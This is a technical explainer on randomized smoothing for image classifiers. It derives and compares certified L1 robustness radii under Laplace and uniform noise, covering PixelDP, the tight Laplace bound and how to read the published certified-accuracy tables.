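# Certified robustness to L1 perturbations from Laplace, uniform and splitting noise

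## Smoothing a classifier with noise and certifying it against L1 changes

Randomized smoothing makes an image classifier provably stable under small changes to its input. It runs a neural network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. The size of that answer's lead determines a distance within which no change to the image can alter the result. The shape of the noise determines which measure of distance fits the proof best. Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes over all the values in the image, researchers have used Laplace noise, uniform noise and splitting noise, which cuts the range of each pixel at a random point.

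Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples, images that look ordinary to a person but that the network misclassifies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, recount that many early defences were supported only by experiments and that stronger attacks later broke most of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size. Most such proofs analyse the network layer by layer or solve an optimization problem over it, and by 2019 none of them had scaled to networks large enough for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it places no limit on size or architecture. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, still described smoothing methods as the only certification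 techniques that scaled to tasks as complex as ImageNet.

### The vote and the certificate

The base classifier f is the ordinary network that classifies each noisy copy. The image x is a list of d numbers, and ε is the random noise. The vote share p_A is the probability, over the noise, that f(x + ε) is the top class A, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up B. The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the largest vote share. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and it is the same for every image.

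The proofs hold for any base classifier f, but the smoothed classifier g is useful only if f can recognize images under noise far larger than the perturbations at issue. A network trained only on clean images does not do this reliably, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images, with the same σ as at test time. The choice of σ trades accuracy against stability. Very wide noise makes g return roughly the same class for every image, so g is extremely stable but very inaccurate.

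A certified radius at x is a distance r within which the prediction provably does not change, meaning that g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ of norm less than r. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, whether or not the predicted class is correct. A misclassified image can have a large certified radius, and so can an image that an attacker has already altered. In their extreme case, a classifier gives the same answer everywhere with a vote share of 0.75, so every input receives a certificate even though the accuracy is poor.

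Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. Computing it requires the true labels, so it can be used to evaluate a method on a benchmark but not to determine whether a user can trust the prediction for a particular image.

### What an L1 budget allows

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Tables of L1 results usually cover radii from 0.5 to 4. At radius 4, an attacker can change four of the 3,072 numbers from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, or turn one black pixel white, which is an L1 change of 3.

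The attacker may also spread the budget of 4 evenly over the whole image, which changes each number by about 0.0013, a third of one grey level (1/255). An image file can't store a third of a level, so on a quantized input, one whose values lie on a fixed grid, the nearest equivalent is to move 1,020 of the 3,072 values by one level each. On an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the same 1,020 changes would reach fewer than one value in a hundred. The certificate has to cover every way of using the budget, from concentrating it on a few values to spreading it over the whole image. Some changes that a person would call harmless fall outside budgets of this kind, and Cullen and colleagues give rotations and translations as examples.

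### Why the vote can move only so far

All the certificates rely on the fact that adding noise to x and to a nearby input x′ produces two largely overlapping distributions of noisy images. The base classifier gives the same answer to the same noisy image, whichever input produced it. The votes for x and x′ can therefore differ only on the part of the distributions that does not overlap, which is small when x and x′ are close.

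*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts this in a general form. A smoothing guarantee combines a measure of the distance between two noise distributions with a function that converts a vote share into the distance up to which the majority vote cannot change. The guarantee must hold for every base classifier. Different kinds of noise lead to different distance measures and functions.

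In the simplest version of the argument, every class's vote share is c-Lipschitz in L1, meaning that it changes by at most c times the L1 distance the input moves. Suppose A leads B by p_A − p_B. If the input moves a distance r, A's share falls by at most c·r and any rival's rises by at most c·r, so A still leads as long as r is below (p_A − p_B)/(2c). Levine and Feizi present the argument in this form, which requires no other information about the network.

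A bound based on overlap alone can be too pessimistic, because it assigns the entire non-overlapping part to the rival class. The exact bound is set by the base classifier that would do worst at x′ among all those with the observed vote share at x. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, identifies this classifier. The worst classifier gives the rival class the noisy images whose probability rises by the largest factor when the noise moves from x to x′, then those with the next largest factor, until the rival's share at x is used up.

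A small invented case shows the mechanism. Let the noise have only four possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

| Outcome | Around x | Around x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

If A has 0.9 of the vote at x, the rival has 0.1. In the worst case, the rival's share comes entirely from outcome 4, whose probability grows from 0.1 at x to 0.4 at x′. That is still below one half, so A wins at x′ under any base classifier with this vote share at x. The cruder overlap argument can't show this. The two distributions share only 0.6 of their mass, so that argument allows the rival to gain 0.4 and tie at 0.5. If A has only 0.7 at x, the rival's share can come from outcomes 3 and 4 together, whose total probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so the rival can win at x′ and the vote share alone can't certify A.

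*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) defines the same quantity for any noise distribution and calls it the growth function. It is the largest probability a set of images can have after a given shift of the noise, given only the set's probability before the shift. The certificate holds when the growth function at 1 − p_A, the probability of all classes other than A, stays below one half for every shift within the budget. For most distributions, the growth function is hard to compute because the set of images with the largest ratios can have a complicated shape in thousands of dimensions.

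### The Gaussian certificate as baseline

With Gaussian noise the shape is simple. The ratio of the shifted density to the original one grows exponentially in the direction of the perturbation δ and is constant at right angles to it. The worst base classifier is therefore a flat cut perpendicular to δ, with class A on the near side and the rival on the far side. Under this classifier the vote share of A after the shift is

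Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse and ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 norm of the perturbation. Setting this above one half gives the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues in L2:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Their full theorem keeps the runner-up's probability p_B separate and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A gives the shorter formula, under which the radius is 1.28σ for p_A = 0.9 and 2.33σ for p_A = 0.99. The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This makes sense because Gaussian noise can reach every point of the space, so p_A = 1 would mean that f returns A almost everywhere.

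Two earlier groups had proved smaller radii for the same noise. Cohen and colleagues showed that no radius larger than theirs can be certified from the vote shares alone, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with exactly these vote shares changes its smoothed prediction. For a linear base classifier with two classes, the formula gives the true distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional base classifier that returns one class on a band around the origin and the other class everywhere else. Its smoothed version gives the same answer at every point, yet the certified radius at the origin can be arbitrarily close to zero. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, attribute such gaps to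 the certificate, which takes the worst case over every classifier with the same response to the noise, so the smoothed classifier may be much more robust than its certified radius suggests.

### Estimating the vote share by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network under Gaussian noise, so the standard procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate. They then draw N = 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that candidate. Reusing the first votes would overstate the candidate's share, because it may have won that count partly by luck.

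The procedure uses the count to compute the Clopper-Pearson lower confidence bound on p_A. This is the vote share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α = 0.001. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure uses it in place of p_A in the radius formula; otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a radius within which g is not robust is at most 0.001 per image. This holds even if the first 100 copies picked the wrong candidate, because a class that is not the true winner has at most half the vote, so the bound on its share exceeds one half with probability at most 0.001. For their L1 experiments, Yang and colleagues kept the 100,000 samples and the failure probability of 0.001 but used 64 copies in the first step.

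For most images this statistical caution costs little. If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to A, the bound is about 0.897 instead of 0.9, and the Gaussian radius drops from 1.28σ to 1.26σ. Unanimous votes are where it bites. If the true share were p, the probability of N votes out of N for A would be p to the power N, so the bound is the value at which this equals α:

α^(1/N) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

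The Gaussian radius is then 3.81σ, and no image can receive a larger one, even if f returns A everywhere. A million samples would raise this maximum only to about 4.35σ. Because of this maximum, certified accuracy curves for a single Gaussian model decline gradually and then drop abruptly to zero.

Certifying a radius is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Prediction without a radius is much faster, because 100 noisy copies are enough for most ImageNet images and take 0.15 seconds.

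### No certificate without a majority

The procedure estimates only p_A and uses 1 − p_A in place of the runner-up's share, p_B, as if one class received all the remaining votes. Cohen and colleagues justify this by observing that votes not for A tend to go to one other class. It also avoids computing a separate statistical bound for each class. Yang and colleagues note that earlier implementations do the same even where the theorem includes p_B.

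The drawback is that an image with p_A at or below one half receives no certificate at any radius. Suppose there are ten classes, A gets 45% of the votes, and the other nine split the remaining 55% evenly, at about 6% each. The smoothed classifier returns A by a wide margin, and the full Gaussian formula would certify a radius of about 0.71σ for these shares. The sampling procedure abstains because it checks only whether A has a majority, and without one, the remaining votes could in principle all belong to one rival.

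Levine and Feizi identify this as the reason that, in the published results, certified accuracy stays below clean accuracy (the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images) even as the radius shrinks towards zero. The gap should be widest at high noise levels, where the top class wins only a plurality of the votes for more images. A method that evaluates every possible noisy copy computes all the vote shares exactly, so it does not need the shortcut.

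### How to read the published tables

Each noise level has its own trained model, and a model that does well at small radii does badly at large ones. Yang and colleagues train models over a range of σ and report the highest certified accuracy that any of them reaches at each radius. They call this curve the upper envelope, and no single model matches it at every radius.

Levine and Feizi tested 15 noise levels from 0.15 to 3.5 on CIFAR-10, and each cell of their table gives the best model's certified accuracy at that radius and identifies the model. In the row that reproduces the uniform-noise results with ordinary training on noisy images, the eight entries come from six different models. The 70.5% at radius 0.5 comes from a model with σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 84.0%, while the 17.1% at radius 4 comes from a model with σ = 3.5 and a clean accuracy of 53.4%. Anyone deploying a single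 classifier has to choose a noise level first and accept the resulting certified accuracy at every radius. Selecting the best model on the same images used to report its accuracy also inflates the figure, but only slightly with thousands of test images.

ImageNet figures have more sampling error than CIFAR-10 figures. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at 110 seconds each would take about 64 days on one machine. Cohen and colleagues instead certified a subsample of 500, and later work on L1 follows their procedure. A proportion near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points when measured on 500 images, compared with 0.5 points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A difference of two or three points between two ImageNet results is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, unless both used the same 500 images, in which case much of the error cancels.

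Each certificate has a 0.001 chance of error, so the published figures are called "approximate certified accuracy". Cohen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the true certified accuracy. If the bound is also allowed a 0.001 chance of failure, it is about 0.2 points below a reported 50% on CIFAR-10 and about one point below the reported figure on 500 ImageNet images.

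## Certificates from Laplace noise

The density of Gaussian noise depends on a noise vector only through its L2 norm. Laplace noise has the same relation to the L1 norm. In each coordinate its density is

(1/(2b))·e^(−|z|/b),

where b is the Laplace scale and √2·b is the standard deviation. This curve has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the Gaussian. Multiplying over all d coordinates gives

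(1/(2b))^d · e^(−‖z‖₁/b).

Suppose the input moves by a perturbation of L1 norm r. By the triangle inequality, the L1 distance between the input and any given noisy image changes by at most r. The density of that noisy image therefore changes by a factor between e^(−r/b) and e^(r/b), however many pixels the image has. All the Laplace certificates start from this bound, but they differ in what they combine with it, and that choice can nearly double the certified radius.

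### Pixels as records in a database

The earliest robustness guarantee for smoothed classifiers came from the theory of data privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, built a defence called PixelDP on a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. An algorithm M meets the standard by randomizing its output. It is differentially private with parameters κ and τ if, for any two databases x and x′ at distance at most 1 and any set S of outputs,

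P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^κ · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + τ.

The parameter κ limits the factor by which any probability can change, and τ allows a small additional change. The privacy literature calls these parameters ε and δ. Distance is usually the number of records that differ, but the definition also works with other distances, including the L1 norm.

Lecuyer and colleagues treat the image as the database and each pixel as a record. Just as a reader of a private output can't tell whether one record has changed, a small change in the pixels hardly changes a noisy classifier's output. The scheme does not protect the training data, although protecting it is the usual purpose of differential privacy in machine learning.

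Two properties make the idea practical. First, any computation on the output of a private algorithm keeps the same guarantee, so the designer can add noise at one point without analysing the rest of the network. Second, the guarantee extends from probabilities to expected values. If M returns a score between 0 and 1, its expected value is the integral of P(M(x) > t) over t from 0 to 1. Each of these probabilities satisfies the inequality above, so the expected score at x is at most e^κ times the expected score at x′, plus τ.

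### From the privacy bound to a radius

PixelDP returns the class with the highest expected score. If the score is 1 for the class that the network picks and 0 for all others, the expected scores are the vote shares p_A and p_B. Lecuyer and colleagues prove that the prediction cannot change within distance 1 if

p_A > e^(2κ)·p_B + (1 + e^κ)·τ.

Laplace noise needs no extra allowance, so τ = 0. For noise on the image itself and a perturbation of L1 size r, the density bound gives κ = r/b, and the radius follows in four steps:

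1. The share of class A falls at most to e^(−r/b)·p_A.
2. The share of any rival rises at most to e^(r/b)·p_B.
3. A still leads if e^(−r/b)·p_A > e^(r/b)·p_B, which is the same as e^(2r/b) < p_A/p_B.
4. Taking logarithms gives the certified radius (b/2)·ln(p_A/p_B).

With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 the radius is 1.10b. Doubling the noise scale doubles it for the same shares.

The paper's recipe for the largest certifiable perturbation is correct if σ means the scale b of the Laplace noise. The paper's definition of that noise correctly includes a factor of √2 in the standard deviation, but the recipe uses σ without that factor. An implementation that sets σ to the standard deviation therefore overstates every radius by 41%.

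### Where PixelDP adds the noise

The noise doesn't have to go on the image. Lecuyer and colleagues also add it inside the network, after an initial part h, provided no connection bypasses the noise. The certificate then has to account for the sensitivity of h, the largest amount by which its output can change per unit of change in the input:

Δ = max ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₁.

Laplace noise of scale b after h gives κ = Δr/b, so the radius becomes (b/(2Δ))·ln(p_A/p_B). If the noise is added directly to the image, Δ = 1. If h is a linear layer with weight matrix W, changing one input value by 1 changes the output by the entries of one column of W, so Δ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. A convolution, the usual first layer of an image network, is also linear, so the same calculation applies. Deeper in the network, designers have to multiply the sensitivities of successive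 layers, so the bound gets looser with each layer, and some common layers have no useful bound. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early.

When noise is added inside the network, ordinary training would enlarge the weights before it until the noise had little effect, and the sensitivity would grow with those weights. To prevent this, the PixelDP training procedure rescales the columns of W so that Δ stays at 1. The theory allows training without noise, but networks trained that way had almost no certified accuracy.

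For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise inside a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and placed the auto-encoder in front of an existing Inception-v3 classifier. They trained the auto-encoder on its own, then fine-tuned the classifier.

PixelDP estimates the expected scores by repeated sampling, and about 300 draws were typically enough to certify a prediction. In the main experiments, the scores are the network's class probabilities, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error. For ten classes, 300 draws and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.10 in each direction. Even if class A has an average score of 1, the lower bound on its expected score is only 0.90 and the upper bound for the rival is 0.10, which gives a radius of 1.10b. Counting votes for the class predicted on each draw instead allows the tighter Clopper-Pearson interval. Lecuyer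 and colleagues found that votes gave higher certified accuracy, partly because they also push the expected scores of the classes further apart.

### What PixelDP measured against L1 changes

Most of the published PixelDP results, including a certified accuracy of 59% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.09, concern Gaussian noise and the L2 norm. The reported attacks were limited in the L2 or L∞ norm, and none was an L1 attack.

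The evidence on L1 is a comparison on CIFAR-10, in which Lecuyer and colleagues added either Laplace or Gaussian noise after the first convolution of a residual network. They set the noise for L1 perturbations of size 0.1:

| | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Largest certified L1 radius | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Certified accuracy at L1 radius 0.19 | 73% | 65.4% |

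When they set the noise for perturbations of size 0.3, Gaussian noise did better, with a certified accuracy consistently 1.5 percentage points higher.

These networks differ in their weight limits and noise levels as well as in the shape of the noise. Laplace noise requires the absolute values in each column of the first layer to sum to at most 1. Gaussian noise requires only the squares to sum to at most 1, which permits larger weights. Gaussian noise must also be wider for the same nominal protection. At size 0.1, with κ = 1 and τ = 0.05 (the values in the main PixelDP experiments), the formulas give a standard deviation of 0.25 for Gaussian noise and 0.14 for Laplace noise. The experiment therefore compares two complete privacy mechanisms and can't show which noise is better for L1 at a given noise level.

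The radii are also small. An L1 radius of 0.22 allows a total change of 56 grey levels across the whole image, which is less than a quarter of the range of one colour value. The network built for perturbations of size 0.1 certifies nothing at 0.5, the smallest radius in most later L1 tables.

### The Rényi-divergence bound

The privacy inequality describes two noise distributions by the largest ratio between their densities, plus an allowance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) replaced it with the Rényi divergence, which averages over the ratios. For distributions P and Q and an order α above 1, it is

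D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over Q. A higher order gives more weight to the largest ratios, and in the limit of infinite order only the largest ratio counts.

Passing the noisy images through a classifier can't increase the divergence between their distributions, so the vote shares at x and x′ diverge by no more than the two noise distributions do. A can lose its lead at x′ only if the divergence between the shares there and those observed at x reaches some minimum. If the noise distributions diverge by less than this minimum, A must still lead at x′.

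For Gaussian noise, the Rényi divergence bound tolerates larger perturbations than PixelDP's. The ratio of two shifted Gaussian densities is unbounded, so the privacy argument needs a positive τ, which makes the robustness condition stricter. The Rényi divergence is finite, at αr²/(2σ²) for an L2 shift of r, and the certificate can use whichever order α gives the largest radius. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as a stronger L2 guarantee but still a loose one, and they also call PixelDP's L1 and L2 guarantees loose.

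*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* also brought stability training into smoothing. Stability training penalizes differences between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its noisy copy. This raises accuracy under noise, and a higher vote share for the correct class gives a larger certified radius under any of the formulas.

### The tight Laplace radius

The privacy argument gives a loose bound because it ignores the fact that the class shares must add up to 1. Suppose there are two classes, A with 0.9 of the vote and B with 0.1. At r = 1.10b, the density factor e^(r/b) is 3. The PixelDP calculation bounds A's share below by 0.9/3 = 0.3 and B's share above by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which allows a tie. But if B's share is at most 0.3, A's share is at least 0.7.

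The tight bound needs only this correction. All classes other than A together hold 1 − p_A of the vote at x. After a shift of L1 size r they hold at most e^(r/b)·(1 − p_A). As long as that is below one half, A keeps its majority, which gives the radius

R = b·ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

For p_A = 0.9, the remaining probability of 0.1 has to grow fivefold to reach one half, so the radius is b·ln 5 ≈ 1.61b. Teng, Lee and Yuan proved this radius with the Neyman-Pearson lemma in a manuscript titled *ℓ1 Adversarial Robustness Certificates*. Yang and colleagues credit them for it, as do Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*.

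Other researchers reached the same formula by different routes. Yang and colleagues bound how fast the probability of a set of images can grow as the noise begins to shift. For Laplace noise, a set with probability p of at most one half can gain at most p/b per unit of L1 distance. The combined probability of the other classes therefore grows at most exponentially at rate 1/b, and R is the distance it needs to grow from 1 − p_A to one half at that rate.

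The growth rate p/b is never more than 1/(2b), so every vote share is 1/(2b)-Lipschitz in L1. This fact alone certifies a radius of b·(p_A − p_B), which is 0.8b in the example and can never exceed b. This simpler Lipschitz argument gives a weaker certificate because it assumes the highest possible rate from the start, when the losing share is still small and can grow only slowly.

Zhang and colleagues search over all base classifiers with the observed vote share for the one that leaves A with the least after the shift. They solve this as an optimization problem with a multiplier on the vote-share constraint. The lowest share that A can have at distance r is

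- 1 − e^(r/b)·(1 − p_A), if this is at least one half;
- e^(−r/b)/(4(1 − p_A)), if A has lost its majority.

The second formula applies once the rival class includes every noisy image whose density grows by the full factor e^(r/b), so that any further images it includes gain less. Both formulas equal one half at the radius R. A duality argument shows that the optimization is tight, so the vote share alone can't certify a larger radius.

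### A classifier that attains the bound

A base classifier f with one flat boundary shows the same limit without optimization. It uses a single colour value of the noisy image, returning B if that value exceeds the clean one by more than t and A otherwise. Laplace noise in one coordinate exceeds t with probability ½·e^(−t/b). Setting t = b·ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))) makes this probability 1 − p_A, so f returns A on noisy copies of the clean image with probability p_A, the vote share that the certificate assumes.

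If that one colour value of the input is raised by t, the input lies on the boundary, half of the noise falls on each side, and A and B tie. Any larger increase makes B win. For p_A = 0.9, the tie occurs at t = 1.61b. A certificate based on p_A alone must also hold for this classifier, so it cannot guarantee a radius larger than t.

The worst attack in this example changes one colour value by the full L1 radius r. Colour values lie between 0 and 1, so no single value can change by more than 1. For radii above 1, the attacker has to spread the change over at least two values, and then fewer noisy images gain the full factor e^(r/b). With two equal shifts of r/2, the region that gains the full factor has probability ¼·e^(−r/b), half that for a single shift. The certificate is therefore slightly pessimistic for valid images at radii above 1, although it remains exact if inputs may take any value.

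The noise scale can also differ from pixel to pixel. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) extends its theory to Laplace noise of this kind. With scale b_i in coordinate i, the density factor is at most exp(Σ|δ_i|/b_i), so the certified region stretches further along the noisier coordinates. An attacker can put the whole perturbation in the coordinate with the least noise, so the guaranteed L1 radius is the smallest b_i times ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))). Uneven noise is therefore worthwhile only if it raises p_A or certifies a larger region overall.

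### When the remaining votes are divided

The tight radius treats all votes against A as votes for one rival. If several classes share them, a certificate that keeps p_B separate can reach further. *TSS*, a work on certifying classifiers against image transformations, covers this case: *TSS* (2020) gives the radius

b·ln(1/(1 − p_A + p_B))

for one-dimensional Laplace noise when p_A is above one half and p_B below it. The formula follows from the requirement that the shares add up to 1. If B has caught up with A, neither has more than e^(r/b)·p_B, and the remaining classes have at most e^(r/b)·(1 − p_A − p_B) between them. The total can reach 1 only if e^(r/b) is at least 1/(1 − p_A + p_B). The Rényi argument for Laplace noise gives the same result in the limit of infinite order, and the reasoning holds in any number of dimensions.

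With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes the tight radius. With more classes it is valid but not always the best available. Suppose A has 0.7 of the vote and no other class has more than 0.1. The *TSS* formula gives 0.92b, while PixelDP's older one gives 0.97b. A sharper radius comes from taking the lowest possible share of A from Zhang and colleagues and requiring it to exceed B's highest possible share, e^(r/b)·p_B:

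(b/2)·ln(1/(4·p_B·(1 − p_A))).

This gives 1.06b in the example. The bound is exact when p_A is at least one half, because a classifier with two parallel boundaries attains it. This classifier predicts A before the nearer boundary, B beyond the farther one, and the other classes between them. A and B tie when the input has moved toward the boundaries by its original average distance to them. The Gaussian formula with separate p_A and p_B has the same geometry.

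If A has a plurality but not a majority, its share can shrink by the full factor e^(r/b), and PixelDP's formula is then exact. For a class with 45% of the vote and nine rivals with about 6% each, it certifies a radius of 1.00b, whereas the one-share formula certifies nothing. The standard sampling procedure estimates only p_A, so it cannot provide this certificate.

### How large the radii are

The table gives both radii for p_B = 1 − p_A, in units of the Laplace scale b. The last row uses the lower bound on p_A obtained from 100,000 unanimous votes.

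| p_A | PixelDP radius | Tight radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20b | 0.22b |
| 0.75 | 0.55b | 0.69b |
| 0.9 | 1.10b | 1.61b |
| 0.99 | 2.30b | 3.91b |
| 0.999 | 3.45b | 6.21b |
| 0.99993 | 4.79b | 8.89b |

The two formulas agree when A barely has a majority. As the vote becomes more one-sided, the gap widens and the tight radius approaches twice the other. The tight bound therefore helps most with images that the network classifies consistently under noise.

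A Gaussian L2 certificate also covers L1 changes up to the same radius, because the L2 norm of a change is never larger than its L1 norm. Yang and colleagues prove that if the noise coordinates are independent and identically distributed with a symmetric, log-concave density, the best possible L1 radius is the value that the noise in one coordinate stays below with probability p_A. Gaussian and Laplace noise both meet these conditions, so their radii can be compared at the same noise level σ, where b = σ/√2. At p_A = 0.9, the Laplace radius is 1.14σ and the Gaussian radius is 1.28σ. At p_A = 0.99, they are 2.77σ and 2.33σ. If the network has the same vote share under both kinds of noise, Laplace noise gives the larger L1 radius only when p_A exceeds about 0.953. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the limits are 6.28σ for Laplace noise and 3.81σ for Gaussian noise.

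All these radii are tiny compared with the noise. The noise in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has an average absolute size of b, so the L1 norm of the noise is about 3,072b, with a standard deviation of only 55b. A radius of 1.61b is about 1/1,900 of that norm.

Zhang and colleagues call this concentration of the noise at a nearly fixed distance from the image the "thin shell" phenomenon. They consider it a weakness because hardly any noisy copies lie close to the original, which makes the copies hard to classify. They propose noise with a density proportional to ‖z‖₁^(−k)·e^(−‖z‖₁/b), where a positive k shifts probability towards the centre and lowers the average L1 norm to (d − k)·b. They report better L1 certificates with this noise than with earlier methods. The change also alters the ratios between shifted densities, so the closed formula for R no longer applies and they compute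 the certificate numerically.

### Measured accuracy of the two bounds

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, tested both Laplace certificates as baselines for a different method of estimating the vote share. With base classifiers trained on noisy images, the certified accuracies in percent were:

| Dataset and certificate | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
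|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PixelDP | 55.7 | 33.2 | 21.6 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, tight | 60.4 | 38.8 | 24.1 | 16.3 | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, PixelDP | 42.8 | 39.5 | 34.2 | 22.8 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| ImageNet, tight | 47.1 | 39.7 | 31.6 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 18.2 |

The tight bound adds only about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the two smallest radii, even though its formula gives a 46% larger radius than PixelDP's at p_A = 0.9. The gain is modest because only some images can benefit. With σ = 0.5 (b = 0.35), certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share of at least 0.944 under PixelDP's formula and 0.878 under the tight one. Certified accuracy rises only by the share of images that the classifier gets right with a vote share between those values. At radius 1.0 the thresholds are 0.997 and 0.970, so the range is narrower.

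PixelDP's bound is ahead in two places, by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0 and by 2.6 points on ImageNet at radius 1.5. If both formulas used the same votes and the same lower bound on p_A, with p_B = 1 − p_A, the tight radius would be larger for every image, so the rows must differ in something besides the formula.

One possible explanation is that the two methods treat the runner-up class differently. PixelDP's condition uses a separate score for each class, whereas the tight formula in its usual form replaces p_B with 1 − p_A. If Lin and colleagues kept that difference, PixelDP's radius would be larger whenever p_B is below 4·p_A·(1 − p_A)². At p_A = 0.7, this holds for any p_B below 0.25, so it would affect many images with a moderate majority. At p_A = 0.99, almost no image would meet the condition, because p_B would have to be below 0.0004.

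Separate training runs or different noise levels could also explain the reversals. Lin and colleagues do not state the noise levels or models used for these baseline rows. If they certified 500 ImageNet images and drew a separate sample for each row, a difference of 2.6 points would be within the sampling error. In their table, the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for uniform noise with a base classifier trained only on clean images rises from 9.2% at radius 1.5 to 10.6% at radius 2.0, which is another sign of separate runs. The certified accuracy of a fixed classifier on fixed images cannot rise as the radius grows, and neither can the best value among several such classifiers.

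The rows for Laplace noise without noisy training give almost no information about the bounds. Their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 lie between 7.1% and 12.8%, and a classifier that always returned the same class would reach 10% at every radius. On ImageNet, the accuracies start below 6%.

Yang and colleagues had earlier reproduced the method of Teng, Lee and Yuan, and their results independently support the figures for the tight bound. At radii 0.5 to 2.0, they found certified accuracies of 61%, 39%, 24% and 16% on CIFAR-10 and 48%, 40%, 31% and 26% on ImageNet, all within one percentage point of the later measurements. Their ordinary training on noisy images matched Teng and colleagues' results with adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed images. At radius 4, certified accuracy fell to 3% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on ImageNet.

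## Certificates from uniform noise

With the same kind of training, uniform noise certifies 18% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 4 and Laplace noise only 3%, even though the formula for uniform noise looks weaker. Uniform noise adds an independent random number between −λ and λ to each colour value, with all numbers in that range equally likely. The half-width λ sets the noise level, σ = λ/√3, and no certified radius can exceed λ.

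Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) derived this certificate in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, as a warm-up for their main subject, noise for discrete data. They called the radius "inadequate" because it cannot exceed λ, and they ran no experiments with it, as Levine and Feizi point out. Yang and colleagues tested it, and uniform noise gave the best L1 results of the noise distributions they tried.

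### Two overlapping cubes

The noisy copies of an image x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, centred on x in a space of d dimensions. A perturbation δ moves the cube without changing its size. In coordinate i, the old and new ranges share a stretch of length 2λ − |δ_i|, which is a fraction 1 − |δ_i|/(2λ) of each. The two cubes therefore share the fraction

∏ (1 − |δ_i|/(2λ))

of their volume, where the product runs over all coordinates and no single change exceeds 2λ.

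This product is at least 1 − ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). With two changed coordinates and the abbreviations a = |δ_1|/(2λ) and b = |δ_2|/(2λ), it equals

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab,

which is never less than 1 − a − b. Multiplying in the other coordinates one at a time gives the general bound. Lee and colleagues use the same inequality to find the worst perturbation. Merging two changes into one of the same total size always reduces the overlap, so the attacker does best by spending the whole budget on a single colour value.

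Suppose λ = 1 and the attacker changes one value by 0.3 and another by 0.1. The cubes share 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075 of their volume, and the bound gives 0.8. If the attacker instead changes only one value, by 0.4, the overlap is exactly 0.8.

A vote share can change by at most the part of the cube that lies outside the overlap. This part is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), and every vote share is therefore 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in L1. The general rule for c-Lipschitz vote shares, a radius of (p_A − p_B)/(2c), gives

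R = λ(p_A − p_B).

Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A gives the form that the sampling procedure uses:

R = 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

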